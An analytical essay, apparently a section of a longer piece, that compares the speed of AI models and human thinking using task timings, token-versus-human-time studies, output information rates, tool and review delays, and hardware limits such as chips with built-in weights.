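If a successful attempt (*s*) and a failed one (*f*) each take 1 minute and half of all attempts succeed, getting a success takes 2 minutes on average, including the failed attempts before it. If failed attempts take 5 minutes, the average rises to 6. A gap that large is realistic. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated material on logic into a form that a computer can check, and the median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. The gap can also be small. On surgery questions in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy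 trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 seconds when it was right.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that someone or something can recognise a failure. Neither is always true. A model may fail the same problem however many times it retries, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

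Last, the record should show how much of the total time was spent waiting for other programs or people. This time counts toward the total because the task isn't finished until the waiting is over, but it should be listed separately because a faster model wouldn't shorten it.

### Human seconds and model tokens

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT made the best-known comparison of this kind in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in the journal PNAS in 2025 covered seven types of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people's answers to the millisecond, but for the models they counted the tokens in the chain of thought. They did this because, de Varda said, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than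 on the effort a problem takes.

The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic was the easiest type for both, and puzzles with coloured grids were the hardest. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) quotes the correlations for DeepSeek-R1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in human time. Across the seven types it was 0.97, which is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual problems.

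Neither correlation shows whether people or models are faster, or by how much. Suppose three problems take people 5, 10 and 20 seconds. A model that writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them has a perfect correlation with human time, and so does one that writes 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. At 50 tokens a second, the first model is 2.5 times as fast as people and the second takes four times as long as they do. The study does show that the same problems tend to be hard for people and models, which is useful for choosing test problems.

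The match also doesn't hold for every task. On the visual puzzles in *MentisOculi*, people took longer as difficulty rose, but Gemini 3 used no more tokens at level 5 than at level 3. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra did 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of tasks as on the easiest, while three of the other models did at most 1.07 times as much.

### Whether the tokens are needed

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, questioned whether the extra tokens help. They varied how much OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the seven tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also used roughly as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add double-digit ones, although people were slower with double digits. Vankov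 and colleagues suspect that models learn in training to write more when a problem looks hard, whether or not it helps.

This matters for timing even if the original correlations are sound. If a model would have been just as accurate with a tenth of the tokens, its measured time mostly reflects the chosen setting. The fairest setting is probably the quickest one that still meets the quality standard, since people in these experiments usually try to answer quickly. Arthur, for example, told participants to be as fast as they could while staying accurate.

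Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human time depends on the reasoning setting. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The average match within tasks was almost identical at all three settings, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89 each time. But the match would be expected to stay the same, because the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the token counts at low and high effort were practically the same. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang infer that the setting caps the number of tokens, while training determines how the model divides them between problems.

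They disagree with Vankov and colleagues about arithmetic. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways, such as adding two numbers versus three, and the harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The disagreement may come partly from the method, because this count includes very small differences, while Vankov and colleagues looked at the size of one difference on a set of 12 problems.

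Hu, Peng and colleagues found that how a model learns to reason has a bigger effect. They studied six smaller models trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The average correlation with human time was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the smaller models. The smaller models also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they were built from. A conversion from human seconds to tokens for one model can't simply be applied to another, even one trained to copy the first model's reasoning.

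### How people and models fail

Wang compared failed and successful attempts, using data from the MIT study and the experiments behind it. On the grid puzzles, the models' failed attempts were on average about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, while people's failures were about 8% shorter than their successes.

Some of this is because hard puzzles take longer and also cause more failures, so Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. People who solved it had spent about 27% longer on it than people who didn't, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Many people seem to give up early when they are making no progress, though not all do. Among people's failed attempts, the median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter and 79 in the slowest.

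The evidence is less clear on other tasks. The results for intuitive reasoning showed the same pattern, but the difference among people was small and could have been due to chance. For relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, and each model made only five to eight mistakes. Each model attempted each problem only once in the data, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same one.

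Leaving out failures therefore understates the time needed per success more for models than for people. If a model fails on half its attempts and its failures take 2.2 times as long as its successes, it needs 3.2 times as long per success as the successful attempt alone takes. For people with the same failure rate and failures 8% shorter than their successes, the figure is 1.92 times. Counting failures would cut a tenfold speed advantage for the model to about sixfold.

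### Converting tokens to seconds

Dividing a token count by the token rate gives a time. This works well if most of the wait is for output. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested a question-answering system for engineers and found that, when the model used chain of thought, response time rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens written. The length of the input made no significant difference.

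If people take *H* seconds and the model writes *N* tokens at *r* tokens a second, the model is faster by a factor of

*H* × *r* / *N*.

*N*/*H* is the number of tokens the model needs for each second a person takes on the task, and the model is faster only if it generates more tokens than that per second. If it needs 100 tokens per human second, it is half as fast as a person when it generates 50 tokens a second, and ten times as fast when it generates 1,000.

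In Arthur's experiment, each person answered 40 questions in a session that lasted 9.2 minutes on average, which gives an *H* of 13.8 seconds per question. This is slightly too high because the session also included practice questions and short pauses. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the people (89.4% versus 78.8%), so any advantage in speed would not come from lower accuracy.

Arthur studied how token counts rise and fall with human time, so calculating a speed ratio requires assuming a value of *N*. The table shows the ratio for three lengths.

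| Tokens per question (assumed) | Time at 50 tokens a second | Model's speed relative to people | Time at 1,000 tokens a second | Model's speed relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 s | 3.5 times | 0.2 s | 69 times |
| 700 | 14 s | about equal | 0.7 s | 20 times |
| 2,000 | 40 s | 0.35 times | 2 s | 6.9 times |

At the ordinary rate of 50 tokens a second, either people or the model could be faster, depending on which plausible output length is assumed. The standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1's token counts was 759, so the largest and smallest counts must have differed by at least about twice that. The model therefore wrote more than 1,500 tokens on at least one question, which would take over 30 seconds at this rate. At 1,000 tokens a second, the model would be faster than people at all three lengths.

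### Ten bits a second

Comparing output rates is simpler than timing a task, and it usually makes models look very fast. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 37 words a second, while an expert typist working at 120 words a minute writes two words a second.

Zheng and Meister's estimate that people think at about 10 bits a second also measures output. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits a second is like picking one item out of 1,024 every second. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports that the two researchers collected measurements spanning nearly a century, of people ranging from memory champions to ordinary decision makers. Most fell between 5 and 20 bits a second.

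A person typing 120 words a minute, at five characters per word, produces 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. At the same number of bits per character, a model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second, or 19 times the human figure. This estimate is a better comparison than the ceiling of 850 bits a second calculated earlier.

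The estimate measures how much information the output contains, not how much thinking produced it. A chess player who spends a minute choosing among 32 equally plausible moves conveys 5 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per second, however deeply they thought.

The comparison also depends on which of the model's tokens count as output. Hidden reasoning corresponds to a person's private thoughts, which Zheng and Meister's figure leaves out. In the test described at the beginning, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max" setting took 231.55 seconds to start its answer and then wrote 103 tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about another 5 seconds. Averaged over the whole 236 seconds, that is 1.6 words a second, or about 8 bits a second, slightly less than the expert typist. The typist's rate, though, doesn't include the time needed to work out what to say.

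### Measured times on short tasks

Some medical studies have timed people and models on the same task. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared how long they took to diagnose emergency patients. The human group took a median of 360.2 seconds. The five models were 26 to 57 times faster, with times ranging from 14.0 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 down to 6.3 seconds for Doubao.

The models' speed advantage was smaller in *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, where people and models rated behaviour in home videos. People took 5 to 10 minutes per video. The fastest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, took 15 seconds, making it 20 to 40 times faster, and its ratings predicted autism with 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode reached 89.6% accuracy but took 61 seconds, only 5 to 10 times faster than people. Thinking mode alone made the models three to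 four times slower.

| Task | People | Models | Models' speed relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis | 360 s | 6.3–14.0 s | 26–57 times |
| Rating a video, fastest model | 300–600 s | 15 s | 20–40 times |
| Rating a video, most accurate model | 300–600 s | 61 s | 5–10 times |

None of these ratios corrects for differences in accuracy between people and models. They cover models from 2024 and 2025, on tasks with ready-made input and short output. A doctor in a real emergency department would spend much of the time examining the patient and waiting for test results, and a model would have to wait for those results too.

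The ratios are similar in size to several of the serial-rate ratios in the previous section, such as 15.5 to 31 for layers and neuron stages. This similarity doesn't confirm that a layer is the right unit, because a model that wrote ten times as much before answering would have the same serial rate but a much lower ratio on the task. The timings count against any claim that models of this kind finish such work millions of times faster than people. To be a million times faster, a model would have to make the diagnosis in 0.36 milliseconds, and an ordinary service takes roughly 20 milliseconds to produce one token.

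### Waiting for tools and people

A model often has to stop writing to search for information, run a program or ask for approval. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* compared models that answered directly with the same models using a system that looks up sources in several rounds. The system raised the average time per question from 54 seconds to 324 seconds.

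The increase varied widely by model. Qwen 3-235B went from 98 seconds to 1,703, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 151 to 283. Some of the added time was spent searching and some writing more text. A timing study should log the two separately, because a faster chip would speed up the writing but might not speed up the searches.

The best evidence for office work comes from the test of OpenAI's Ultrafast service. If about 12% of the standard service's time went to things other than writing tokens, as estimated earlier, even a model that wrote tokens instantly would finish those tasks only eight or nine times faster.

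Software work involves even more waiting, because programmers test their changes and colleagues usually review them. In a made-up but plausible example, a programmer repairing a large program spends 180 minutes reading, thinking and writing code. She runs the tests four times at 5 minutes each, and a colleague takes 40 minutes to review the result, for a total of 240 minutes.

A model does the same repair by writing 30,000 tokens, which takes 10 minutes at 50 tokens a second. Running the tests six times adds 30 minutes, and the review still takes 40, for a total of 80 minutes. Including the tests and review reduces the model's speed advantage over the programmer from a factor of 18 to a factor of three.

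Suppose the reviewer rejects the model's first attempt, and the second takes just as long. The model then needs 160 minutes in total, compared with 240 for the programmer, whose work passed the first time.

| What the time includes | Programmer | Model at 50 tokens a second | Ratio | Model at 1,000 tokens a second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and writing | 180 min | 10 min | 18 | 0.5 min | 360 |
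| Tests as well | 200 min | 40 min | 5 | 30.5 min | 6.6 |
| Review as well | 240 min | 80 min | 3 | 70.5 min | 3.4 |
| One rejected attempt as well | 240 min | 160 min | 1.5 | 141 min | 1.7 |

Making the model 20 times faster at writing would save less than 10 of the 80 minutes, because the tests and the review take 70 minutes at any token rate. Shortening each test run from 5 minutes to 1 would save 24 minutes.

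Delays before the review starts can matter more than all of this. If the code waits 15 hours overnight before the colleague looks at it, the programmer's repair takes 19 hours in total and the model's, if accepted the first time, takes 16 hours and 20 minutes. The programmer's repair then takes only about 1.2 times as long as the model's, although the model did its own part 18 times faster.

Elapsed time also doesn't show how much of that time people are free to do other work. When the model does the repair, a person spends only 40 minutes, reviewing it. When the programmer does it, the work takes 220 minutes, not counting the test runs. Using the model therefore cuts elapsed time by a factor of three and human work by a factor of five and a half. While one copy of the model waits for a test, the hardware can run another, so a company with hundreds of repairs to make may gain far more in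 throughput than in the speed of any single repair, provided it has enough reviewers.

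## How much faster the hardware could run

The clock-speed ratio doesn't accurately measure how fast today's models run, but it may better predict how fast future hardware could run them. Current chips use the same arithmetic circuits for billions of weights in turn, and spend much of each pass fetching those weights from memory. A chip built for a single model could avoid both delays and run much closer to the speed its clock allows.

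### A multiplier for every connection

An AI chip engineer argued in the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that the brain has separate hardware for every connection, because each synapse handles only its own signals, and that a machine could copy this by giving every weight its own multiplier. This circuit would multiply an input by the weight and add the result to a sum.

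By his estimate, an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers. To run a model with 175 billion weights, it would have to put about 310,000 weights through each multiplier for every token, which would take about 0.18 milliseconds even if the weights arrived instantly. Hardware with one multiplier per weight would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers, but it could do all the multiplications in a matrix multiplication in parallel.

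The engineer allowed one clock cycle for a layer's multiplications and nine for everything else. At a billion cycles a second, a layer would take 10 nanoseconds and a 100-layer model would finish a pass in one microsecond. It could write a million tokens a second for one user, 20,000 times as many as an ordinary service that writes 50 tokens a second.

Such a machine would complete 100 million layers a second, which is 500,000 to a million times the brain's 100 to 200 neuron stages a second. This is roughly the same million-fold ratio as the one between clock cycles and spikes.

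Ten cycles per layer is optimistic for a transformer, because each layer has six matrix multiplications in a row. A pass through Gemma 3 27B takes up to 11,662 arithmetic operations in sequence, by the earlier count. At one operation per cycle, a pass would take 11.7 microseconds, compared with 0.62 at ten cycles per layer. The model would still write about 86,000 tokens a second and complete 27,000 to 53,000 layers in the time a neuron takes to complete one stage. A real chip could be faster or slower, because several simple additions may fit into one cycle, while a single multiplication can take eight.

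### Signals crossing a large machine

Erdil replied that a machine with so many multipliers would be too big to run at full speed. He imagined one with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, nearly 6,000 times as many as the 175-billion-weight model needs. At the density of an H100, they would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock whose signal had to cross the machine on every tick could not run faster than about 300,000 cycles a second. A pass would also take many ticks, because the layers have to run in order.

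The engineer answered that modern chips don't use a single clock. He would spread the multipliers over something like 10,000 optically linked chips and have a cluster of chips compute each layer. Each part could then run at full speed on its own clock. Another commenter agreed that the clock rate would stay the same, but said messages between distant parts would take more cycles. Erdil asked whether that wouldn't have a similar effect on the time per token.

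He was right that separate clocks don't remove the delay, but they can greatly reduce it. With a common clock of 300,000 cycles a second, the 1,000 cycles of a 100-layer pass would take 3.3 milliseconds, which allows 300 tokens a second. With separate clocks, the layers could occupy 100 square regions in a ten-by-ten grid. In a machine 1.4 kilometres wide, each region would be 140 metres wide, so a signal that crossed every region once would travel 14 kilometres, which takes 47 microseconds at the speed of light. Adding one microsecond for computing gives about 21,000 tokens a second, 70 times as many as with the common clock.

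The machine could also be much smaller than Erdil assumed. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the HC1, the Taalas chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into it, which holds 8 billion weights on 815 square millimetres. At that density, 10<sup>15</sup> weights would need 125,000 chips with a total area of about 100 square metres. Laid out in a square, they would measure about ten metres on a side, compared with the kilometre Erdil assumed.

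The table applies the same calculation to three machines, each with 100 layers and one microsecond of computing per pass.

| Weights and density | Width of the machine | Signal delay per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion, H100 density | 18 m | 0.6 microseconds | 630,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup>, H100 density | 1.4 km | 47 microseconds | 21,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup>, HC1 density | 10 m | 0.3 microseconds | 750,000 |

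These delays are minimums, because signals in real cables travel more slowly than light and the chips would need space between them for power and cooling. But distance alone doesn't rule out a very fast machine, even with 10<sup>15</sup> weights.

### Heat and energy

Another commenter on Erdil's post argued from power density, the heat a device gives off per unit of volume. A desktop processor produces about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick. He put the brain at about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times less. Engineers usually use extra power to raise the clock rate, at least up to about 5 billion cycles a second, where chips begin to reach physical limits. He therefore expected that if someone worked out how to run the brain's computations in silicon, they could run many orders of magnitude faster.

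The argument shows that there is room for a speedup, but not how large it would be. If silicon needed 1,000 times as much energy as the brain for the same thinking, its 100,000-fold advantage in power density would allow only a 100-fold speedup in the same volume. Engineers could also use the extra power for more parallel work, which wouldn't shorten a chain of dependent steps.

A common objection is that the brain is slow because it has only about 20 watts, and it gets the most thinking out of that energy by spreading it over a huge number of slow parts, each with its memory close by. A conventional chip has fewer, faster circuits and uses much of its energy to move data to them. On this view, simulating a large, slow circuit with a small, fast one can use up the chip's whole speed advantage.

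This explains why evolution produced slow brains, but a data centre can use far more than 20 watts. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip with a circuit for every weight keeps memory and arithmetic together, as the brain does, while running at electronic speeds. An HC1 card uses about 200 watts, so 125,000 of them would use 25 million watts and cost about $2,500 an hour to power. That is a lot for one mind at human speed, but if the mind did 10,000 hours of human thinking in each hour, the electricity would cost about 25 cents per hour of thinking.

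### A limit study of conventional chips

Chips that read their weights from memory have much lower limits. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how fast such systems could run if software wasted no time and data always arrived when needed. The researchers, at NVIDIA, estimate the time per token roughly as

max(arithmetic time, memory time) + 3 × layers × time per exchange,

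where an exchange is a point at which chips combine their results. The full version adds a small delay when different chips handle different layers.

With the memory in current GPUs, 128 chips could run Llama 3 405B at up to 776 tokens a second for one user. Faster types of memory would allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, even with a text of 128,000 tokens. Davies and colleagues concluded that reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms, such as ones that generate more tokens in parallel.

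The exchanges between chips help explain why, because a 100-layer model needs 300 of them per token. The study's assumed time per exchange is 0.2 microseconds for a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds for more than 16. Even if reading and arithmetic took no time, the exchanges would take 60 microseconds per token in the small group and 450 in the larger one, which limits the model to about 16,700 and 2,200 tokens a second. Most of the delay in a 1.5-microsecond exchange comes from coordinating the chips rather than from the distance between them, since light could travel 450 metres in that time.

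### Chips with the weights built in

The HC1 comes closest to the engineer's proposal. It has 53 billion transistors, and Taalas says a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the keys and values of earlier tokens.

At 17,000 tokens a second, a pass takes 59 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each layer takes about 1.8 microseconds, or 1,800 cycles if the clock runs at a billion cycles a second. That is 180 times the engineer's ten cycles. Attention may be part of the reason. As *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out, a chip with built-in weights doesn't have to fetch them, but it still has to move keys and values around and multiply them by numbers that change with every token. Heat doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because 200 watts over the chip's area is only about 25 watts per square centimetre.

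Even so, the HC1 completes 544,000 layers a second, or 2,700 to 5,400 in the time the brain takes to complete one neuron stage. The speed comes from Taalas's own test, which used about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

The main drawback is that the weights can't change. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, says that Taalas, the company he co-founded, can turn a new model into a chip in two months by redesigning only two metal layers. The chip also accepts small add-on sets of weights for fine-tuning. Bajic acknowledges that storing weights in 3 or 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse, and says the next generation will use a standard 4-bit format. That should help, since *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for another fixed-weight chip, cites methods that store weights in 4 bits and lose less than 1% accuracy on benchmarks.

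Larger models need many chips. Zuhair reports in *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* that Taalas gives a speed of 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-R1 on 30 chips. That figure probably comes from a simulation, because the only finished product Taalas announced at its launch in February was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Taalas planned to deploy a leading-edge model on its second-generation chips this winter.

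The chipmaker AMD has since moved to buy Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's August report, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). It was still unclear in late November how AMD would combine the technology with its other products, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026).

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a fixed-weight system that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Giving each weight its own multiplier would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. Every part of the silicon would have a different pattern, so the manufacturer would need more than 200 sets of photomasks (the stencils used to print circuits), which would cost about $6 billion.

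The researchers found a way to use far fewer multipliers. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so many of the 2,880 inputs to an artificial neuron share a weight. Since *ax* + *ay* = *a*(*x* + *y*), the chip can add up the inputs that share a weight and then multiply each sum once. Each neuron then needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880, and the pattern of wires determines which input goes to which sum. The whole system fits on 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres. Most of the photomasks are the same for every chip, which helps bring the estimated cost of design and set-up down to $184 million.

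The design's headline speed of 249,960 tokens a second is its total throughput across all users. The system works like an assembly line with 216 stages, six for each of the model's 36 layers, and each stage can work on a different user's text. When all 216 stages are full, each user gets about 1,160 tokens a second. Liu and colleagues give 2,940 tokens a second for the same model on a Cerebras wafer. If that is the speed for a single user, as seems likely, the existing machine is faster for one person than the proposed one. The advantages of the new design, which nobody has built, are cost and energy.

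### Gwern's projection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern is more optimistic in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025). He starts with a demonstration in which a Cerebras system ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1,500 milliseconds. He would not be surprised if that time could fall to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup.

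His list has ten ways to save time:

1. Design programming languages that take fewer tokens to write.
2. Stop a computation early when the answer is clear, or run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best.
3. Shorten the chain of thought.
4. Train the model to do that reasoning in a few forward passes.
5. Shrink the model, or merge several layers into one wide layer.
6. Run the chips at higher clock rates, with stronger cooling.
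7. Build more specialized chips.
8. Fix the model's weights in the hardware.
9. Retrain the model as one mass of logic gates with no separate layers.
10. Use different hardware, such as circuits that compute with light.

Many of these reduce the number of serial steps instead of making each step faster, so the projection doesn't depend on a 150-fold faster chip. If the demonstration spent all its time writing, it produced about 2,250 tokens. Writing the same number in 10 milliseconds would require 225,000 tokens a second. If a better language and shorter reasoning cut the output to 225 tokens, 22,500 tokens a second would be enough. The HC1 already reaches 17,000, though with a much smaller model.

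Gwern's figure of 10 milliseconds is a guess about what might be possible rather than a calculated limit. He gives no separate estimate for each improvement, and the savings may not multiply. For example, merging layers leaves less time for a faster chip to save. Some changes could also make the answers worse. He imagines clock rates of 100 billion cycles a second, about 20 times the rate at which ordinary chips begin to meet physical limits. He doubts that anyone would need to write complicated programs in milliseconds.

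### What cost rules out

The engineer who proposed a machine with a multiplier for every weight didn't expect anyone to build one, because slower systems that share their hardware among many jobs bring in more revenue from the same silicon and power. He also saw little use for a million-fold speedup, since robots can't move that fast and cameras can't gather enough light to produce new images at that rate. Research would also have to wait for physical processes.

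Sharing a fixed-weight chip to keep it busy slows each user down less than sharing a GPU does. A single user of the 216-stage assembly line would leave 215 stages idle at any moment, but other users can fill them without slowing the first one down.

The up-front cost is harder to avoid. Liu and colleagues estimate that designing and setting up chips would cost $38 million for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and $462 million for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Spending that much could make sense for a model that millions of people use for a year, but less so for one that is replaced after a few months. Putting new weights into the gpt-oss-120b system would cost $44.3 million each time.

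A machine with 10<sup>15</sup> different weights would need about 133,000 chips in this design. The photomasks for new weights cost about $2.3 million per chip, so the masks alone would cost about $300 billion. At H100 density, Erdil's machine would need about 2 billion chips, which would cost $60 trillion at the $30,000 per GPU that Liu and colleagues assume. Nobody has trained a model with that many weights, so there are none to build into the hardware.

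The last table puts these speeds in terms of layers and neuron stages.

| System | Status | Tokens per second for one user | Layers per neuron stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on an HC1 | Built | 17,000 | 2,700–5,400 |
| gpt-oss-120b with built-in weights | Designed | about 1,160 | 210–420 |
| 100 layers on a few conventional chips, counting only exchanges | Calculated limit | 16,700 | 8,300–16,700 |
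| Gemma 3 27B at one operation per cycle | Calculated | 86,000 | 27,000–53,000 |
| 100 layers at ten cycles each | Calculated | 1 million | 500,000–1 million |

Existing hardware can therefore run several thousand layers in the time one neuron stage takes, but only for a small model from 2024. Running tens of thousands in that time looks physically possible but would need hardware that nobody has built. The million-fold figure also requires each layer to finish in ten cycles, about 180 times faster than on the HC1 if the HC1's clock runs at a billion cycles a second.

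## Choosing the quantity and checking a published claim

People who dispute how fast AI thinks disagree about what to measure, so even a chip that finished a layer in ten clock cycles would not settle the question. Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, recommends comparing throughput, the total arithmetic that brains and models each do. Some of his critics prefer to compare how long each takes on the same tasks.

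### The case for throughput

Erdil prefers arithmetic throughput to tokens per second because better models often write more slowly, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. A program that printed random tokens would score higher than both on tokens per second. Arithmetic throughput also accounts for how much work a model does on each token.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Erdil puts the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, roughly the same as one H100 chip, though the chip draws 700 watts and the brain 20. He estimates that a leading model of 2024 needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, such a model could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far more than the 50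 that one user received.

Erdil applies the same measure to whole populations. Eight billion people at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s. If all the world's AIs together did orders of magnitude more than that, he would accept that AI thinking had become faster than human thinking in an important sense. Matching the human total would take 8 billion H100s.

### How much arithmetic a brain does

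These comparisons depend on the figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts. The most common way to estimate the figure is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses. If 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each have 10<sup>4</sup> connections and fire once a second, 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arrive every second. Allowing one operation per spike gives 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

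The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Five spikes a second would give 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 operations per arriving spike to cover interactions within dendrites, which would give 10<sup>18</sup> even at one spike a second.

Carlsmith thinks that somewhere between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would plausibly be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> as its central value and warns that its counts of "brain-equivalents" are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the number of H100s needed to match humanity runs from 80 million to 800 billion.

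Carlsmith also warns against treating any of these figures as the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing example is a steel one. An engineer could calculate how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

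One of Erdil's critics made the related objection that FLOP/s measures what users can get out of a chip, but when applied to a brain it measures a guess about what happens inside. The critic added that another process might produce the same thoughts with much less arithmetic. Erdil replied that the computation needed to run GPT-4 today matters even if later software will do the same job with a tenth as much, and that the same is true of the brain. That is a good reason to count operations when planning hardware, but it doesn't make the count a measure of speed.

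### Why more arithmetic may not mean a faster answer

Liu and colleagues criticize reporting a model's computation as a single number of FLOPs, because this treats parallel and serial work as interchangeable. Erdil's comparison of a brain with a language model, which counts 200 successive matrix multiplications per token, shows the problem. If a brain could do each multiplication in one neuron stage of 5 to 10 milliseconds, it would take 1 to 2 seconds per token. To reach 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, it would have to work on 1,000 to 20,000 separate texts at once, still taking 1 to 2 seconds per token on each.

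The same limit applies to adding more machines or more people. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in order, parallel work can't speed the job up by more than a factor of 1/*s*. Suppose a project takes one worker 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. An unlimited number of equally fast workers would still need 10 days.

Throughput is a good measure of how much thinking a population can do, but it is of little use for predicting how soon a particular thought will be finished.

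### Task time and serial rate

The critic who wanted to compare speeds only on tasks that both systems can do suggested focusing on the hardest of them. Erdil replied that a calculator would then think faster than GPT-4. The critic answered that it does for arithmetic, because speed is always relative to a class of tasks.

Erdil and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. Erdil mainly worried that people go from "AI thinks faster" to "AI will speed up history" without much argument. The critic agreed that AI can speed up history only once it can make the kind of progress that people make, and that its speed at that work is what would matter then.

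The best objection to task time is that the set of shared tasks can make the machine look fast, because people tend to say that AI can do something only after it does it at a convenient speed. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997, when programs on ordinary computers could match the best people only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in normal time, but it needed a supercomputer. Whether machines were faster or slower than people at top-level chess therefore depended on the hardware. Future models might also become slower than people at the hardest tasks if they have to search through many possibilities.

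Serial rate measures only how long a chain of reasoning fits into a given time. Suppose a proof needs 5,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model writes 10 tokens per step. At 50 tokens a second, the proof takes 1,000 seconds, and running more copies of the model won't finish it in ten minutes. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes 50 seconds. But serial rate doesn't measure how much each step achieves, and a person might prove the same result in 50 steps.

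### Which quantity answers which question

| Question | Quantity to report | Details to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reacts first? | Latency | Start and end of the timing, batch size |
| How long a chain of reasoning fits before a deadline? | Serial rate | Unit of step, steps needed |
| Who finishes a research project first? | Task time | Standard of the result, failed attempts, waiting |
| Which population produces more in total? | Throughput of finished work | Number of copies, quality, share of time in use |
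| Can a machine emulate a brain in real time? | Simulated seconds per real second | Level of detail, memory, communication speed |

Latency matters most in contests. Gwern points out in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to the opponent's move before the throw is complete. Gwern adds that speed, accuracy and intelligence can partly substitute for one another, so a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a slower hand. A competitor who can plan ahead may still beat one with lower latency.

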